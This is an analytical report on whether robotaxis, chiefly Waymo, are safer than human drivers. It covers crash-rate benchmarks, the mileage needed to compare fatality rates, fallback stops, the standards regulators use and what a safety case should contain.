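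The two studies give very different injury crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at IIHS calculate 1.27. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.87. Most of the remaining gap is probably because the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be 64% lower than 1.87, instead of the 90% reduction it reports for the city. Waymo's choice of area is fairer in principle. Its crash rate is well below the human rate by either method, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on that choice.

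Insurance claims can be used to check safety without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers generally. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it was not independent of the company.

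### What the comparisons leave out

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports an objection from Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan. He considers the comparison with human driving unfair because Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour (56 km/h) or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark only partly answers this objection, because many other roads are also fast. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The results therefore provide little evidence about safety on freeways, where stopping in the lane is most dangerous.

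Driverless cars also spend much of their time empty. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Empty cars lower the injury rate without making the driving better. But Waymo points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off airbags fell about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

A third difficulty is that the software changes. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a new version might be much worse. Waymo responds that dividing the miles into smaller portions makes the statistics less informative. Both points are right, so there is good reason not to rely on crash rates alone.

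Other operators provide much less evidence. The IIHS researchers found 41 reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars but had no mileage data to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every American operator that reports to NHTSA. It compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data but cannot show how often each operator's vehicles crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) lists five injury crashes for Zoox and two for May Mobility between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some with a safety driver aboard. Tesla reported none in that period, but it redacts the descriptions of its crashes.

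China has driverless fleets of comparable size but almost no public crash data. Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles. Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that government censors remove posts showing automated vehicles crashing or having problems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Apollo Go's cars are as safe as Waymo's.

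### How many miles would settle the question of deaths?

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles is too few. Suppose that a fleet's true death rate is r per mile and deaths occur independently. The chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so after N miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

upper bound ≈ 3 / N

Showing that a fleet is safer than the American average requires an N large enough to bring this bound below the national rate. As the national rate falls, the fleet must drive more miles to show this.

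| Period | US deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.26 | 238 million |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 273 million |
| First half of 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 294 million |

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives the annual rates, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives the latest rate. The full-year 2025 rate is a better benchmark than the latest one because death rates tend to be lower in the first half of the year.

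Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 273 million even if nobody had died. But its fleet had been involved in two fatal crashes by the time it had covered 127 million miles, although Zipper writes that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. With two deaths, the upper bound rises to about 6.3/N, and the fleet would need about 570 million miles. If there were no more deaths by June 2026, the bound would be 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the national rate. In August, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that another person had died, in Dallas, after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

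Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles by two deaths and concluded that Waymo's death rate was higher than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles. Two deaths are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes rates far better and far worse than average. The comparison is also biased against Waymo because one of the deaths occurred in a seven-car crash in San Francisco. National statistics count such a death once across the miles of all seven vehicles, but this calculation attributes it entirely to Waymo.

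If Waymo's true death rate is half the national one, we would expect six deaths in about 1.1 billion miles. With exactly six, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be just below the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. With more than six, the fleet would have to drive further to get below that rate, so Koopman's estimate of around 2 billion miles for a clear comparison is reasonable. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If the mile count restarted with every major update, it might never reach a billion.

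### Do low crash rates show that the fallback works?

A crash rate measures a vehicle's overall performance, mostly on trips where nothing has failed. A fleet could have an excellent record because its cars avoid crashes that other people's mistakes would cause, and still handle its own rare faults badly. For the same reason, a low crash rate does not prove that removing the human backstop made the cars safer. Proving that would require comparing identical cars on the same roads, with and without an attentive person ready to intervene.

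In crash-report data from Teoh and colleagues, the automated car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 19 of 105 reportable crashes with no driver aboard (18%), compared with 4 of 53 with a driver aboard (8%). Test drivers may have prevented some crashes that the automation would have caused. But the numbers are small, the two groups came from different companies and places, and shares of crashes do not show how often either group crashed.

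A person aboard can also cause a crash. In Atlanta in January 2026, a May Mobility safety driver fell asleep with one hand on the steering wheel. According to Understanding AI, the hand stopped the automation from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

Companies testing in California have had to report test drivers' interventions for years, but it is hard to tell from these records how often a car needs a person. A cautious driver takes over when the car would have coped, and a company that tests in difficult traffic records more interventions than one that stays on easy roads. To know how many interventions prevented a crash, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done next.

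The best evidence about stopping comes from individual cases. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports of 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, usually through no apparent fault of the Waymo. Where the Waymo may have contributed, it had nearly always stopped in a bad place or for too long. Waymo wrote the reports, so they may favour its cars, but this weakness still appears in them.

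In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

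This crash does not count in Waymo's comparison, because nothing touched the Waymo. Police records of human drivers' crashes also leave out vehicles that nobody hit, but this exclusion favours driverless cars if they stop in odd places more often than people do. A record of fallback performance would have to include every unplanned stop, with its location, its duration and any crash it caused among other vehicles. Such a record would include the 1,600 or so long stoppages during San Francisco's power cut, which barely affect a crash rate.

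### Safer than which driver?

The comparisons above use the average of everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The researchers add that having a lower crash rate than people does not make a driverless service "safe".

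Regulators have set a higher standard than the average driver. UN Regulation 157 refers to a competent and careful human driver, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same words. China's benchmark is a qualified and attentive driver. Waymo tests its vehicles against a similar model, a driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. If they had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs, according to the company's own benchmark.

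Waymo's stated goal, the absence of unreasonable risk, is a different kind of standard because it does not depend on what any human driver could do.

A hypothetical emergency shows how far these standards differ. A child runs out from behind a parked van, 15 metres in front of a driverless car. The automated system starts braking after half a second. In its place, the attentive person in the table would start after 1.15 seconds, as would the driver in the simpler UN model. The system and the person both brake at 6 metres per second squared.

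| Speed beforehand | Attentive person | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Hits the child at 50 km/h | Hits the child at 35 km/h |
| 30 km/h | Hits the child at 8 km/h | Stops after 10 m |

No person could avoid the child at either speed. Under the "better than average" standard, the crash at 35 kilometres per hour counts toward a total, and the company passes as long as that total stays low. Under the UN's standard, the result depends on when the test begins. If it begins when the child appears, the crash is unpreventable and the car only has to reduce the harm, which it does. But a careful driver might already have slowed beside parked vans, especially near a school. China's wording puts more weight on attention than on caution, though a qualified driver should also know when to slow down.

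The test of unreasonable risk is the strictest in this case. Slowing to 30 kilometres per hour for 100 metres adds about 5 seconds to the trip, and the automated system could then have stopped in time. The fact that no human could have done so does not excuse the system. The test's weakness is that somebody must decide what is reasonable, and the manufacturer usually decides first.

The same problem arose in a real crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school at drop-off time, causing minor injuries. According to Understanding AI, Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour (27 to 10 km/h), faster than a human could have. The car was under the limit of 25, but 40 feet (12 metres) away the limit was 15. Its braking would pass a test that began when the child appeared, but that test would not show whether a careful driver would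 have been going more slowly. The National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation.

Human benchmarks work less well for faults in automated vehicles. A vehicle might lose sensing on one side and keep driving, or the same error might stop a hundred vehicles at once. Human drivers do not fail in these ways, so a regulator has to judge the risk directly.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence from tests, analysis or experience. The UN's 2026 rules require manufacturers to provide one. Waymo says its safety case covers the system, the methods and measures used to validate it, and the results. The company also says it sets criteria for acceptable risk before releasing new software. It treats the crash statistics as a check after release.

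For a Level 3 car, the case has to include the user who does not respond. It should state how often that is likely to happen, how often driver monitoring misses it, and where the car then stops. For a driverless vehicle, the claim is that no failure depends on a person for a safe outcome, and the case should provide evidence on at least these points:

- which faults and departures from the design domain can occur, including those that disable a system together with its backup;
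- how many the vehicle detects, and how quickly;
- what it can still do after each fault, and why it stops where it does;
- what happens if the remote link fails or the whole fleet needs help at once;
- how the vehicle protects passengers and people outside after it has stopped;
- which evidence remains valid after a software update.

Faults that the system fails to detect can cause more serious crashes than faults that end with a stop in a traffic lane. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has 20 serious faults per million miles. If 2% end with a stop in a traffic lane, and 1 in 100 of those stops leads to a serious crash, these stops cause 0.004 serious crashes per million miles. If the system also fails to detect 1% of the faults, and half of those lead to a serious crash, the undetected faults add 0.1 per million miles. That added rate is about nine times the total rate of serious crashes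 that Waymo has recorded, so a car with Waymo's record must have far fewer faults or detect far more of them.

Instead of waiting for faults to happen on the road, engineers can disconnect a camera or cut the power to a computer on a test track, and repeat the test thousands of times in simulation. By the same 3/N rule, they need about 3,000 tests without a bad outcome to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 fault in 1,000 ends badly. That is feasible, unlike driving a billion miles with each new version of the software, but the result applies to real cars only if the tests resemble the faults those cars will have. The Golden Gate car followed a wrong route to a place where it could not continue. None of its parts was broken, so tests limited to hardware faults would have missed the problem.
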